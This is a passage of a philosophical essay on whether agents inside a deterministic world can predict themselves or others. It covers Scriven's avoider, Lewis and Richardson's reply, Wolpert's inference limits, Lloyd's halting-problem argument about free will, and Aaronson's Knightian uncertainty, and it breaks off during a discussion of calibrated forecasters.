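People, unlike photons, often respond to forecasts about them. A driver whose insurer refuses to cover collisions may realize that the insurer expects another accident, start driving more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. The forecast is then one of the causes of what happens. Some philosophers have argued from cases like this that even in a deterministic world, nobody within it could predict everything that happens.

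### Popper and MacKay

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a computer that predicts the world is also a physical part of that world. To predict everything, it would have to predict its own calculations, and Popper doubted that it could. To describe everything it was doing, it would also have to describe the work of producing that description, so the description would never be up to date.

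Popper also appealed to Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose someone plans to ask the computer tomorrow whether the information it then holds is consistent. Popper argued that the computer could not predict today whether it would be able to answer. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers later replied that a computer built to respond to every mathematical question with an error message could easily predict that response.

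In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács explains Popper's more lasting point, that a predictor can treat another system as separate only until that system learns something about the predictor. After that, the system's behavior depends on the predictor's, so the predictor also has to predict its own behavior.

Starting in 1960, the brain scientist Donald MacKay made a similar argument about people. He supposed that the brain works like clockwork, and that scientists can study a woman's brain without disturbing it and calculate that she will choose tea. If they tell her and she believes them, the new belief changes her brain. They based the forecast on her brain without that belief, so it may no longer hold. MacKay concluded that no single account of her future choice is true for both her and the scientists.

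This claim is too strong. As long as the scientists keep quiet, their forecast is true, even if telling her would have made it false. Even when she hears it, the change in her brain may not affect what she drinks. She might agree with the forecast and choose tea.

### Scriven's avoider

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered someone who cares more about not being predicted than about which option they get. Suppose a diner would get 10 units of enjoyment from the fish and 7 from the paella. If surprising the predictor is worth more than 3 units, the diner will always order whichever dish the predictor does not expect. Later writers call such a person an avoider.

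An avoider who hears a forecast can violate it, but the predictor can prevent this by keeping the forecast secret. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." His avoider therefore repeats the predictor's calculation, works out the forecast and does something else. If this works, keeping the forecast secret does not help the predictor.

The proof assumes that the avoider knows all the information the predictor uses and, before choosing, can calculate anything that follows from it about the choice. Suppose this information correctly implies that the avoider will order the fish. The avoider works out that the predictor expects the fish, and orders the paella. The forecast was therefore false, which contradicts the assumption that it was correct. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must either contain a falsehood or imply no forecast.

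An avoider could also toss a coin, but a predictor who guesses would still be right half the time. If the avoider instead duplicated the forecast and did the opposite, the predictor would never be right. This strategy can fail when there are several predictors. If one forecasts fish and another forecasts paella, a diner with only those two options can't prove both wrong.

In a deterministic world, however, complete information does imply the choice. An avoider who could calculate everything this information implies would discover what they were going to choose and then choose something else, which is impossible. So no avoider with complete information can have all the abilities that Scriven's proof requires, because their calculation must fail somewhere.

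### Can both finish calculating?

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), by David Lewis and Jane Richardson, identifies the flaw in Scriven's argument. A failed forecast proves little if the predictor ran out of time, so Scriven's predictor must be able to finish calculating. But the avoider must also be able to finish, or it will have no forecast to violate. The more calculation either one does, the more the other has to do to keep up.

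Scriven assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and illustrate it with two charts. On each, the horizontal axis shows how much calculation the avoider can do, and the vertical axis shows how much the predictor can do. One region contains the points at which the predictor finishes, and another those at which the avoider finishes. In the first chart, the regions overlap at the upper right, so both finish if both have enough computing power. In the second, the regions don't overlap, so the two can't both finish however much computing power they have.

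Simple numbers show how either could happen. Suppose each side needs 4 units of calculation plus half of whatever the other side has. If both have 10 units, each needs only 9, and both finish. But suppose each has to go through the whole of the other's calculation and then take one more step. If the predictor has p units and the avoider has a, both can finish only if

p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1

No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Whichever of the two has more computing power wins. If the predictor finishes and the avoider does not, the avoider never learns the forecast and cannot oppose it. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess.

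Lewis and Richardson argue that the predictor cannot succeed by working out its forecast and then reversing it, because the avoider duplicates the final forecast, however many times the predictor reverses it, and does the opposite.

They accept that for every predictor, there could be an avoider it cannot predict. But it does not follow that there could be an avoider no predictor can predict, which is what Scriven wanted to show. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem that every system of axioms of a certain kind leaves some truth unproved. The comparison supports only the claim that each predictor could face some avoider it cannot predict, because a stronger system can prove the truth that the first system could not.

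Scriven could instead imagine an avoider with no limit, who postpones the choice until the calculation is done. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then be unlimited too. If either finished, the other eventually could as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

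They offer little direct argument against the premise, except that they find its consequence incredible. But in a deterministic world, the contradiction in Scriven's conditions is a direct argument against it. If the predictor could finish and reach the correct forecast, an avoider who also finished would have to make that forecast false.

### Forecasts that the agent hears

In 2010 Rummens and Cuypers revived the puzzle in a form that requires no calculation by the avoider. At noon, a predictor must print a forecast P, which is either 0 or 1. At one o'clock, an agent performs an action A, which is also either 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if P = A. They add two conditions. Under the revelation condition, the agent learns P before acting. Under the opposition condition, an agent who learns P does the opposite, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy

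P = not-P

If the agent sees the prediction and does the opposite, neither 0 nor 1 can be a correct prediction. More knowledge or a faster computer cannot help the predictor. The agent doesn't need a mind or free will. It could be a lamp that shows green when someone predicts red by pressing a red button, and red when someone predicts green by pressing a green one.

An agent's action can depend on a forecast of 0 or 1 in only four ways.

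| The agent's rule | Action if the forecast is 0 | Action if the forecast is 1 | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always do 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do what the forecast says | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |

So revealing a prediction does not by itself make accurate prediction impossible. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. Suppose 54% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and the candidate loses half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. A pollster who publishes 54% will be wrong, because the candidate will get only 52%. But a forecast of about 52.7% will come true, because it lowers the candidate's support by about 1.3 points.

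Scriven answered that voters may respond too abruptly for this to work. If 6% of the electorate desert the candidate as soon as a forecast shows a win, the candidate gets 48% after any forecast of a win and 54% after any forecast of a defeat, so neither forecast can be right.

### Why an outsider has no trouble

Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it cannot find a correct forecast to print. In the contest with the contrary agent, it will print 0 and the agent will do 1. An outsider who knows the initial state and the laws can predict both events. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The outsider faces three:

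- The initial state and the laws fix P.
- The initial state and the laws fix A.
- The outsider's own forecast, P*, must equal A.

The outsider has three equations and three unknowns, P, A and P*, so it can always find a solution. The embedded predictor also has three equations, the last of which is P = A, but only two unknowns. The laws already fix both P and A, and nothing guarantees that they are equal.

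But the embedded predictor can know everything the outsider knows. It can work out that it will print 0 and that the agent will therefore do 1, and it can record the 1 on a card that the agent never sees. If it printed the 1 instead, the agent would do 0. So the predictor can have a correct forecast even though it can't announce one. By Eagle's definition, the agent's action is not even unpredictable for this predictor, because its credence in that action can be 1.

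Scriven overlooked a related distinction between what information implies and what a person can infer from it and use. The information he calls I can imply what the avoider will do even if a particular person cannot derive that prediction and use it without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers point out that drawing a conclusion is a physical event, unlike the logical relation between statements.

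They also answered Lewis and Richardson by considering three cases. If the predictor and the agent both calculate at a finite speed, the winner depends on the details, but for any given predictor one can choose a faster agent, so no embedded predictor can foresee everything. If both are infinitely fast, the forecast flips between 0 and 1 forever. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can win by waiting until the agent has no time left to react, but this hardly counts as prediction. Rummens and Cuypers rule out this last tactic by requiring the predictor to print its forecast by a fixed time, well before the action.

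With this deadline and an agent that reads the forecast instead of calculating it, the argument works without the Compatibility Premise. It also reverses the order of the quantifiers, since a single simple lamp defeats every predictor that has to tell it the forecast. But this changes the question, because Scriven wanted to show that even secret forecasts must fail. Lewis and Richardson's objection still stands in that case.

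### Other explanations of the puzzle

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) gives two reasons why determinism does not make a perfect predictor inside the world possible. One is that nobody inside the world can collect enough information. In Newton's physics, a list of particles and forces fixes the future only together with the claim that nothing else exists, and a predictor can never establish that claim by collecting more facts. In special relativity, no influence travels faster than light. To be certain what a lamp will do in one minute, a person standing beside it would have to know the present state of everything within 18 million kilometers, because a signal from anywhere in that region could reach the lamp in time. But the light that would show the person that state has not reached them yet.

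The other reason is interference, meaning that the forecast affects the event. Ismael imagines asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whether it displays "yes" or "no", the answer is wrong.

Interference explains the predictor's failure with the lamp much better than missing information does. In practice, nothing 18 million kilometers away will affect a few wires and a bulb. An engineer who sees which button someone presses can predict the color almost perfectly. The predictor fails only because it has to give its forecast by pressing one of the buttons.

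Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022) raises another difficulty for the argument from missing information. A predictor that cannot know the complete state of the world might still guess it correctly. If it also guessed the laws correctly and calculated without error, its forecast should be right, yet the lamp would do the opposite of what it forecast. Dorst asks what prevents such a guess.

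Dorst's answer draws on the Humean view of laws. On this view, laws are patterns in everything that ever happens, much as a melody consists of all its notes, and they do not make events happen. Dorst compares the predictor to someone who must guess which melody a pianist is playing by striking a key on the same piano. If the guesser has to signal each guess with a note that does not belong to the guessed melody, every guess will be wrong, because that note becomes part of the melody being played. In the same way, the predictor's forecast and the lamp's response help determine the laws, and they do so in a way that makes the predictor's guess about those laws wrong. Dorst admits that this works only if the future does not exist yet, because otherwise the facts that make up the laws would already be settled.

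This seems too much to accept. If a predictor starts from the true state and the true laws, its calculation has to cover everything that affects the lamp, including its own result. If the predictor always announces that result and the lamp does the opposite, a correct result would have to be its own opposite. So whatever the laws are, the predictor cannot both finish the calculation correctly and announce the result. Dorst notes that Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin think the impossibility needs no further explanation.

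Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, reaches a similar conclusion with a row of five dominoes. Someone has pushed the first, and a predictor must signal whether the last will fall by putting a heavy block into one of two slots. The predictor must signal "it will fall" by putting the block where it props up the last domino, and "it will stand" by putting it where the domino can fall. Anyone who understands dominoes can see that the task is impossible. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that people cannot make a prediction while acting to falsify it, and that it reveals no gap in determinism.

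Victor Gijsbers instead connects the puzzle to Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. As Takács reports, Gijsbers argues that an agent can defeat a predictor if it can run the predictor's procedure and then do the opposite of what it finds. The agent therefore does not need to hear the forecast, and even a predictor outside the world will fail if it relies on that procedure.

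This shows that every procedure fails to predict some agent, but it doesn't rule out another procedure predicting that agent. If the first procedure finishes with a forecast, an outsider can follow the agent step by step and see it do the opposite. Syrakos adds that Turing's theorem concerns whether a program will *ever* do something, and that the program's state after any given number of steps remains predictable. With a deadline, the question becomes how quickly a program can predict its own output. Rummens replied to Gijsbers in 2024 that the theorem is mathematical and has no bearing on physical agents. That is too dismissive, since physical computers can run the programs the theorem describes.

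### No device can infer itself

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general limit that assumes nothing about the laws of physics. Let u be a complete possible history of the universe. A device has a setup, X(u), which includes the question someone puts to it, and a conclusion, Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose we want to know a fact Γ(u), such as whether tomorrow will be wet or dry. The device infers Γ if for each possible value γ there is some setup x such that, in every possible history with that setup,

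Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

So the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be wet?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be dry?"

No device can infer its own conclusion, which is the case where Γ is Y. If one could, it would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion −1?" In every history u with that setup, Y(u) would have to be 1 exactly when Y(u) is −1, which is impossible.

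Wolpert extends the result to pairs of devices. Suppose every setup of one device is compatible with every setup of the other. If the first can infer the second, it has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. If the second can infer the first, it has a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. In a history with both setups, Y₁ would equal −Y₁, which is impossible. So at most one of the devices can infer the other.

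The theorem applies to memory and observation as well as prediction, because the definition does not involve time. Wolpert (2017) adds in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that the theorem would hold even for devices more powerful than any computer.

But Wolpert's standard for inferring a fact is demanding, since a device fails if there is even one question about the fact that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. The device that cannot answer "Is your conclusion −1?" can still answer "Is your conclusion 1?" correctly, whatever it concludes. Wolpert also proves that although every device fails to infer some fact, some other possible device can infer that fact, as with Lewis and Richardson's avoiders.

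Which physical state counts as the predictor's conclusion also matters. If the conclusion is the digit that Rummens and Cuypers's predictor prints for the contrary agent, the predictor cannot infer the agent's action. The theorem does not rule out this inference when the conclusion is a private entry in the predictor's memory that the agent never learns.

### Does everything look random from the inside?

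A broader argument, based on size, applies even when no agent defies the prediction. No part of a system can simulate the whole perfectly, because it would have to contain a copy of everything, including itself. Any simulation inside the system must therefore leave something out, and the missing parts will affect events in ways the simulation can't predict. On this argument, even a deterministic system looks random from the inside.

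The first step is right only if we count the states the system can really be in. Ten switches have 1,024 possible arrangements, while nine of them have only 512, so the nine cannot have a different arrangement for each arrangement of the ten. But if all ten switches always move together, the system has only two states, and a single switch is enough to represent both.

The step from missing information to randomness is weaker, because an observer can lack information and still predict well. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever a visible switch and a hidden switch are in different positions, and the visible switch is up half the time. If the hidden switch is also up half the time, regardless of anything the observer can see, the lamp is random to that observer. But if the hidden switch is up only one time in ten, an observer who sees only the visible switch can still predict the lamp correctly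 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The missing information often hardly matters. Clairaut calculated the return of Halley's comet from inside the solar system, without simulating every object in it. An event is random to an observer only if the missing facts affect it in a way that makes everything the observer does know useless for predicting it. The defenders of Bohmian mechanics therefore needed their proof of statistical independence, because it was not enough to point out that an observer is smaller than the universe.

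### When predictor and agent are the same

A mind that forecasts its own action, and can take the forecast into account when it acts, automatically meets the revelation condition. Takács argues that this makes self-prediction impossible. When a person reads a forecast of their own decision, their brain state changes, so the forecast may no longer apply. They then need a new forecast that accounts for their having read the first, and so on without end.

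But a new brain state does not always lead to a new decision. Peter may forecast that he will have coffee with breakfast, notice the forecast, and still have coffee. He behaves like the agent who does the same thing whatever the forecast. Someone who forecasts that they will keep a promise, and keeps it partly because they said they would, is closer to the agent who follows the forecast. Ismael compares making a decision to answering "What are you about to display?", a question to which any answer is correct. Only the opposition condition rules out a correct forecast in every case, and most people rarely meet it.

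Even a contrary person may know what she is going to do. Suppose a walker always takes the opposite path from the one she announces. If she is about to say "left", she can be sure she will go right. But if she announced "right", she would go left. She is in the same position as the predictor that prints 0 even though it has computed that the agent will do 1.

A walker who does the opposite of whatever he firmly expects to do cannot correctly predict which path he will take. If he expects to go left, he goes right. He may still be able to give each path a probability that fits what he does, but he cannot make a definite forecast and hide it from himself. Yet his choice need not involve any physical chance, and a friend who can tell which path he expects to take will predict it correctly every time.

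## A program asked what it will decide

The contrary walker cannot forecast his own path because he acts against whatever he expects. Most deciders have no such urge, but Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that even a deterministic one cannot, in general, work out its choice in advance. On this view, a decision can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable, especially to whoever is making it, and this unpredictability is why people feel they have free will.

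Lloyd treats a decider as a program that reads a question and answers yes or no, or never answers. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the known laws of physics, so he means the argument to cover a dog deciding whether to fight or flee as well as a machine.

### The halting problem

Lloyd starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To know whether it will stop, we would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is false.

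Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If someone had a perfect tester, they could write a program C that reads the text of any program and uses the tester to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. C would loop forever if the tester answered "it stops", and stop if the tester answered "it runs forever". When given its own text, C would therefore do the opposite of whatever the tester answered about it, so the tester could not be perfect.

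So no general method can tell, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will ever answer, let alone what the answer will be. Lloyd adds that a method allowed some mistakes must still fail in some fraction of cases, although better methods can make that fraction smaller and smaller.

Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real decider has. A computer with 20 bits of memory has only about a million possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have repeated a state, and it will loop forever. Real decisions also have deadlines. Lloyd accepts that the halting problem may therefore have little practical importance, and gives a second argument for deciders with limited time.

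### Deciders with a deadline

Suppose every decider has T steps to answer, where T can depend on the length of the program and the question, and failing to answer in time counts as no. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by the deadline has to fight. Running the decider for T steps now always predicts its decision. Lloyd asks whether any method could always be faster.

We can number all the deciders and all the questions. The table shows how the first four deciders might answer the first four questions.

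| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Diagonal reversed | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers in bold. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on down the full list, so no decider on the list gives exactly these answers.

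Suppose someone had a general method for predicting deciders that was always right and always finished a few steps before the deadline. They could use it to write a program that produces the bottom row. Given question k, the program would predict decider k's answer to question k and then give the opposite. This program would meet the deadline, so it would be on the list, perhaps as decider 9,000. But then its answer to question 9,000 would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

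The method fails if it simply runs each decider and watches. Given question 9,000, decider 9,000 starts to simulate itself. The simulated copy starts to simulate another copy, and so on. The deadline passes before the decider produces an answer, so the official answer is no. The method can report this correctly, but only after the decider's time has run out.

Lloyd concludes that any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. However, his proof assumes that if the prediction takes T steps, the program that reverses it does too, when copying the question and reversing the answer take extra steps. Simulation adds even more steps, because a program that imitates another has to look up each instruction before carrying it out.

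The time hierarchy theorem makes the argument precise. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that if one time limit grows faster than the square of another, programs with the longer limit can solve some yes-or-no problems that no program with the shorter limit can. A program must be able to keep track of the limits as it runs. The next year, Stearns and Fred Hennie showed that the longer limit need only grow faster than T log T, where T is the shorter limit. The factor of log T reflects the extra time needed to simulate a program on a standard model of a computer. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 20 when T is a million.

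### From the theorem to a mind

The theorem is correct, but Lloyd draws more from it than it supports. He claims that a decider able to simulate any program, including itself, takes longer to simulate its own decision than to make it. But a machine could be able to simulate any program described to it and still answer yes to every question put to it directly. If someone asks how it will answer tomorrow's question, it can say "yes" at once and be right. Lloyd has shown that no single method works for all deciders, but not that each decider must fail to predict itself. Lewis and Richardson made a similar objection to Scriven's argument about the avoider.

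Even decider 9,000 is hard to predict only for the method it contains. Someone who knows that this method is always right can infer that decider 9,000 must run out of time on question 9,000, and so can immediately predict that it will answer no.

The theorem also guarantees only that some cases are hard. Lloyd acknowledges this, but elsewhere writes that anyone who wants to predict people's decisions must do at least as much computing "on average" as those people do. The proof doesn't cover averages, and it allows a method that is almost instant for all but one question in a billion. Similarly, P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some instances of a problem are hard, while cryptographers need problems that are hard on average.

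The theorem concerns the number of steps in a computation, so an outsider with a faster computer can still predict the decision before it is made. Suppose a decider takes a million steps at a million steps per second. An outsider who needs 100 steps to simulate each of them, but whose computer is a thousand times faster, will have the answer in a tenth of a second, while the decider needs a full second. Aaronson (2013) makes this reply to arguments like Lloyd's in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on physics and free will. The outsider needs only somewhat more computing power than the decider, and can seal the forecast in an envelope until the decision is made. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist might predict someone's decision before they know it themselves, and claims only that the decision would still be open from their own point of view.

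Finally, a decider may need a long time to find its answer and still be far from random to itself. Suppose a program tests whether a number near one billion is prime by trying every possible divisor up to about 31,600. About one in 21 numbers of that size is prime. The program can check the last digit before it starts dividing. If the digit is even or 5, the answer is no. If it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, the probability of a yes rises to about one in eight. The program often can't be sure of its answer until it has finished, but it can almost immediately predict that answer better than the base rate alone would allow.

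### Lunch at Josie's

Lloyd proposes four questions to test whether someone is likely to believe they have free will. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model my own behavior and that of other deciders, at least partly? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? He writes that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat fails the test because it can't model anything, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass.

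But a man who has eaten porridge every morning for thirty years could truthfully answer yes to all four questions about his breakfast. Lloyd gives a similar example. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order his usual half portion of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice.

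She did not simulate his brain, and she surely did far less work than he did over the menu. So this choice, at least, was not random to everyone. It was not random to Lloyd either, because he could remember the same lunches she could. He didn't use them to forecast his order, so at most he failed to foresee it.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram had already given a similar explanation of apparent freedom in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do requires almost as many steps as the process itself.

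His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of colored cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Suppose a cell turns black whenever it or either of its neighbors is black. If the row starts with one black cell, it will have 2t + 1 black cells after t steps, so it will have 2,000,001 after a million steps. This process is reducible, because a formula gives the result directly.

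Rule 30, which Wolfram made famous, is almost as simple. If a cell's left neighbor is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbor is black. If its left neighbor is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbor are both white. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell's color in successive rows is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on. Wolfram found no formula for this sequence, and the obvious way to find the millionth color is to work out all the rows before it.

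Wolfram strongly suspects that the brain is irreducible in this way. Its parts may all follow definite laws, but no one could use a simpler law to predict what the whole brain will do. He adds that this unpredictability arises from the brain's own workings and needs no outside source of randomness. In his view, people call the behavior free mainly because they cannot readily predict it.

This could explain why a deterministic process looks free, but Wolfram does not prove that brains are irreducible. Even if they are, it might not matter for most predictions. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, point out that astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. Similarly, Lloyd's lunch order is easy to predict, even if there is no shortcut for predicting the firing of every nerve cell in his brain.

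### The cook and the safe

Krumm and Müller think Lloyd and Wolfram both overemphasize speed. They ask us to imagine John Smith, an emotional cook who can make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Another morning he remembers a trip to Vietnam and makes pho.

Suppose physics is deterministic and a computer can simulate it exactly. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail, then lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates the night and the next morning. If the computer finishes early, they can tell John, before he has thought of his wife, that he will make the omelette. If it finishes a week after that morning, they can open the safe in front of him and show that the simulation also ended in the omelette, though the computer received no information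 from that morning.

Either result might make John doubt that his thoughts had anything to do with his choice. Krumm and Müller argue that he should have free will in both cases or in neither, so the speed of the simulation is irrelevant. They also cite the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's objection to Wolfram, that a will can appear free without being free.

Krumm and Müller think it matters how the computer got the answer. If it used some unrelated shortcut, John might have reason to worry. But perhaps any successful simulation would have to contain something that corresponds to his memory of his wife. In that case, they suggest, John could identify himself with the pattern of thoughts and feelings that would be the source of the choice both in his kitchen and in the safe. They call this computational sourcehood.

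They conjecture that it is typical. A universal computer can reproduce the output of any program, and they suspect that every universal computer does this, for most programs, by some form of step-by-step simulation. The universal computers described in textbooks work this way, but the conjecture has proved hard to state exactly.

The conjecture can't hold for every program. One program might calculate an enormous prime number, discard it and output nothing, and a universal computer could be built to recognize this program and skip the calculation. Krumm and Müller therefore claim only that the conjecture holds for a sufficiently diverse set of programs.

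They then have to define what it means for one computer to contain an image of another's work. They first tried requiring that some simple rule could read the original program's current state from the state of the simulating computer. They show that this allows too much, because a machine that only counts steps would then qualify as simulating every program. If the count is 500, the rule can take the program's input, run the program for 500 steps and report the result.

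The requirement can also wrongly exclude a faithful simulation, such as one that keeps nearly all of the simulated memory in a code that no simple rule could read. Krumm and Müller's latest version instead requires that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the simulator. They have not yet defined "similar" or settled the conjecture.

Even if it is true, it concerns computers that reproduce every program's output exactly. Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch without an image of his thoughts about chile. Speed may not matter for whether John is free, but it does matter for whether he can foresee his own choice, because he has to work out what he will have for breakfast before he eats it.

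### Prediction by cheating

Eagle argues that a prediction should be a reasonable judgment, informed by a theory, about behavior that is still unknown, rather than a memory of what the system did before. By that standard, a mind that can't find its choice any faster than by choosing doesn't predict the choice by making it. Eagle calls this kind of thing "prediction by cheating". Someone who could set any deterministic system's starting conditions at will could do the same by letting the system run and using it as a simulation of itself.

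When a mind makes a choice for the first time, reaching the decision does not seem to count as predicting it. A program that finishes its calculation and prints "yes" has not forecast its answer, because it already has the answer by then. If this counted as prediction, every program that answered a question would have predicted itself perfectly, and no mind could produce an output it had not foreseen.

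Running a copy, by contrast, looks like real prediction, though an extremely laborious one. If the computer in the safe finishes before breakfast, the scientists learn that John will make an omelette before he has made it, and they have good reason to expect the copy and the original to agree.

A program could do something similar by rehearsing. It could work out its answer to a question at noon and store it. If asked at 12:05 what it will say at 1:00, it could look up the stored answer. Eagle's wording might exclude this, since the program is remembering what it did. But the program also relies on a theory that the same program will give the same answer to the same question, and Lloyd's wife relied on a similar theory about her husband. Eagle's rule therefore seems to exclude only cases where someone waits for an event and then reads off the result.

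A mind that learns its choice by choosing has not predicted that choice, although it may then be able to predict the action that follows. For example, someone who decides at noon to see a film that evening has good evidence about where they will be at eight.

### When even the odds are unknown

Aaronson looks for freedom in a different kind of unpredictability. In a discussion of his essay, he wrote that he did not see how complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, sheds much light on free will. He does not think ordinary chance is enough for freedom either. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probability precisely, and nobody thinks the atom is free. If a machine could scan a person and give equally reliable probabilities for everything they might do, Aaronson would find it hard to see why we should still call them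 free.

Aaronson therefore proposes that free will requires choices to which outsiders cannot even assign reliable probabilities. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Aaronson does not present this requirement as a full account of free will.

He also suggests where it might come from. The universe may have begun with tiny quantum states whose probabilities nobody can know, and some of these "freebits" may have survived undisturbed until now, perhaps in light left over from the early universe. Quantum theory doesn't allow an unknown state to be copied, so nobody could learn a freebit's state without disturbing it. If a freebit determined which choice someone's brain made, no outsider could have known the odds of that choice. Aaronson is skeptical of this picture and says it would be refuted if people turned out to be as predictable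 as comets.

Critics reply that one can always assign probabilities, however little one knows. In the comments on *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson’s “The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine”*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, the forum's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Knightian uncertainty is a fact about the mind of the person who is unsure, and that it still has to be turned into betting odds. Another commenter suggests how a superintelligence could do this if it knew everything about a brain except one freebit. It could treat all the freebit's possible states as equally likely, simulate the brain for each, and add up the results.

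Aaronson asks why a freebit's possible values should be treated as equally likely, especially when there are many freebits and small mistakes can add up. Suppose a choice depends on whether most of 10,000 independent bits are 1s. The probability that most are 1s is about 50% if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but about 98% if each has a 51% chance of being 1. He grants that he would use methods like the commenter's if forced to bet, but says that another equally rational person might arrive at different odds. He also doubts that a rational person must always be willing to take one side of a bet. Such a person might buy a ticket that pays a dollar if someone accepts a job for up to 30 cents, sell it for at least 70 cents, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

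The critics seem right that people can assign a probability without knowing the odds, but Aaronson also seems right that such a probability may be much less reliable than the one physicists have for an atom. He knows of no way to prove that an uncertainty is Knightian, but thinks scientists could rule out Knightian uncertainty for a particular system. They would need a model whose probabilities matched how often things happened, and evidence that those probabilities came from quantum theory rather than from the scientists' ignorance.

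Unknown odds would not make a mind random to itself. Someone who has accepted 70 of the last 100 invitations can use that 70% base rate to predict their next answer, even if no theory explains it. If they accept nearly every invitation from friends and turn down most of the others, they can predict their next answer more accurately by looking at who sent the invitation.

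## Formal reasoners that give probabilities to their own outputs

A person's past answers are a good guide to the next one, as long as making the forecast doesn't change the answer. A reasoner that acts on its own forecasts needs a forecast that remains correct after the reasoner takes it into account. Sometimes neither "yes" nor "no" meets this condition, but a probability may.

### Too many consistent answers, or none

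In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky describes a calculator that, when someone types 2 + 3, works out what it is going to display instead of working out the sum. Any number it displays, such as 42, would be a correct prediction of its display. But the most obvious way to build this calculator would never produce an answer, because it would simulate itself simulating itself until it ran out of memory.

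The contrary lamp has the reverse problem, since no yes-or-no forecast of it can be correct. To compare the two cases, suppose a device announces a probability p that it will output 1. It then outputs 1 with probability f(p), which may depend on the announcement. The announcement is correct if

f(p) = p

If the device always matches its announcement, every p is correct, as with the calculator. If f(p) is 0.9 − 0.5p, only 0.6 is correct. If f has no jumps, at least one p is correct, because the graph of f runs from the left side of a square to the right side and must meet the diagonal. But if the device outputs 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, the graph jumps over the diagonal, and no p is correct.

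### Ten rounds against a contrary opponent

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match long-run frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain, before seeing any weather, that it will be calibrated.

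Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. In the counterexample, the probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, a forecast of 30% makes rain 80% likely, and a forecast of 80% makes it 20% likely.

Dawid gave a simpler version in the same year that does not need randomness. An opponent sees each forecast and outputs 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecaster follows Laplace's rule, adding one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0 to the record so far and forecasting the resulting share of 1s.

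| Round | Forecast probability of a 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 43% | 1 |
| 7 | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 44% | 1 |
| 9 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 45% | 1 |

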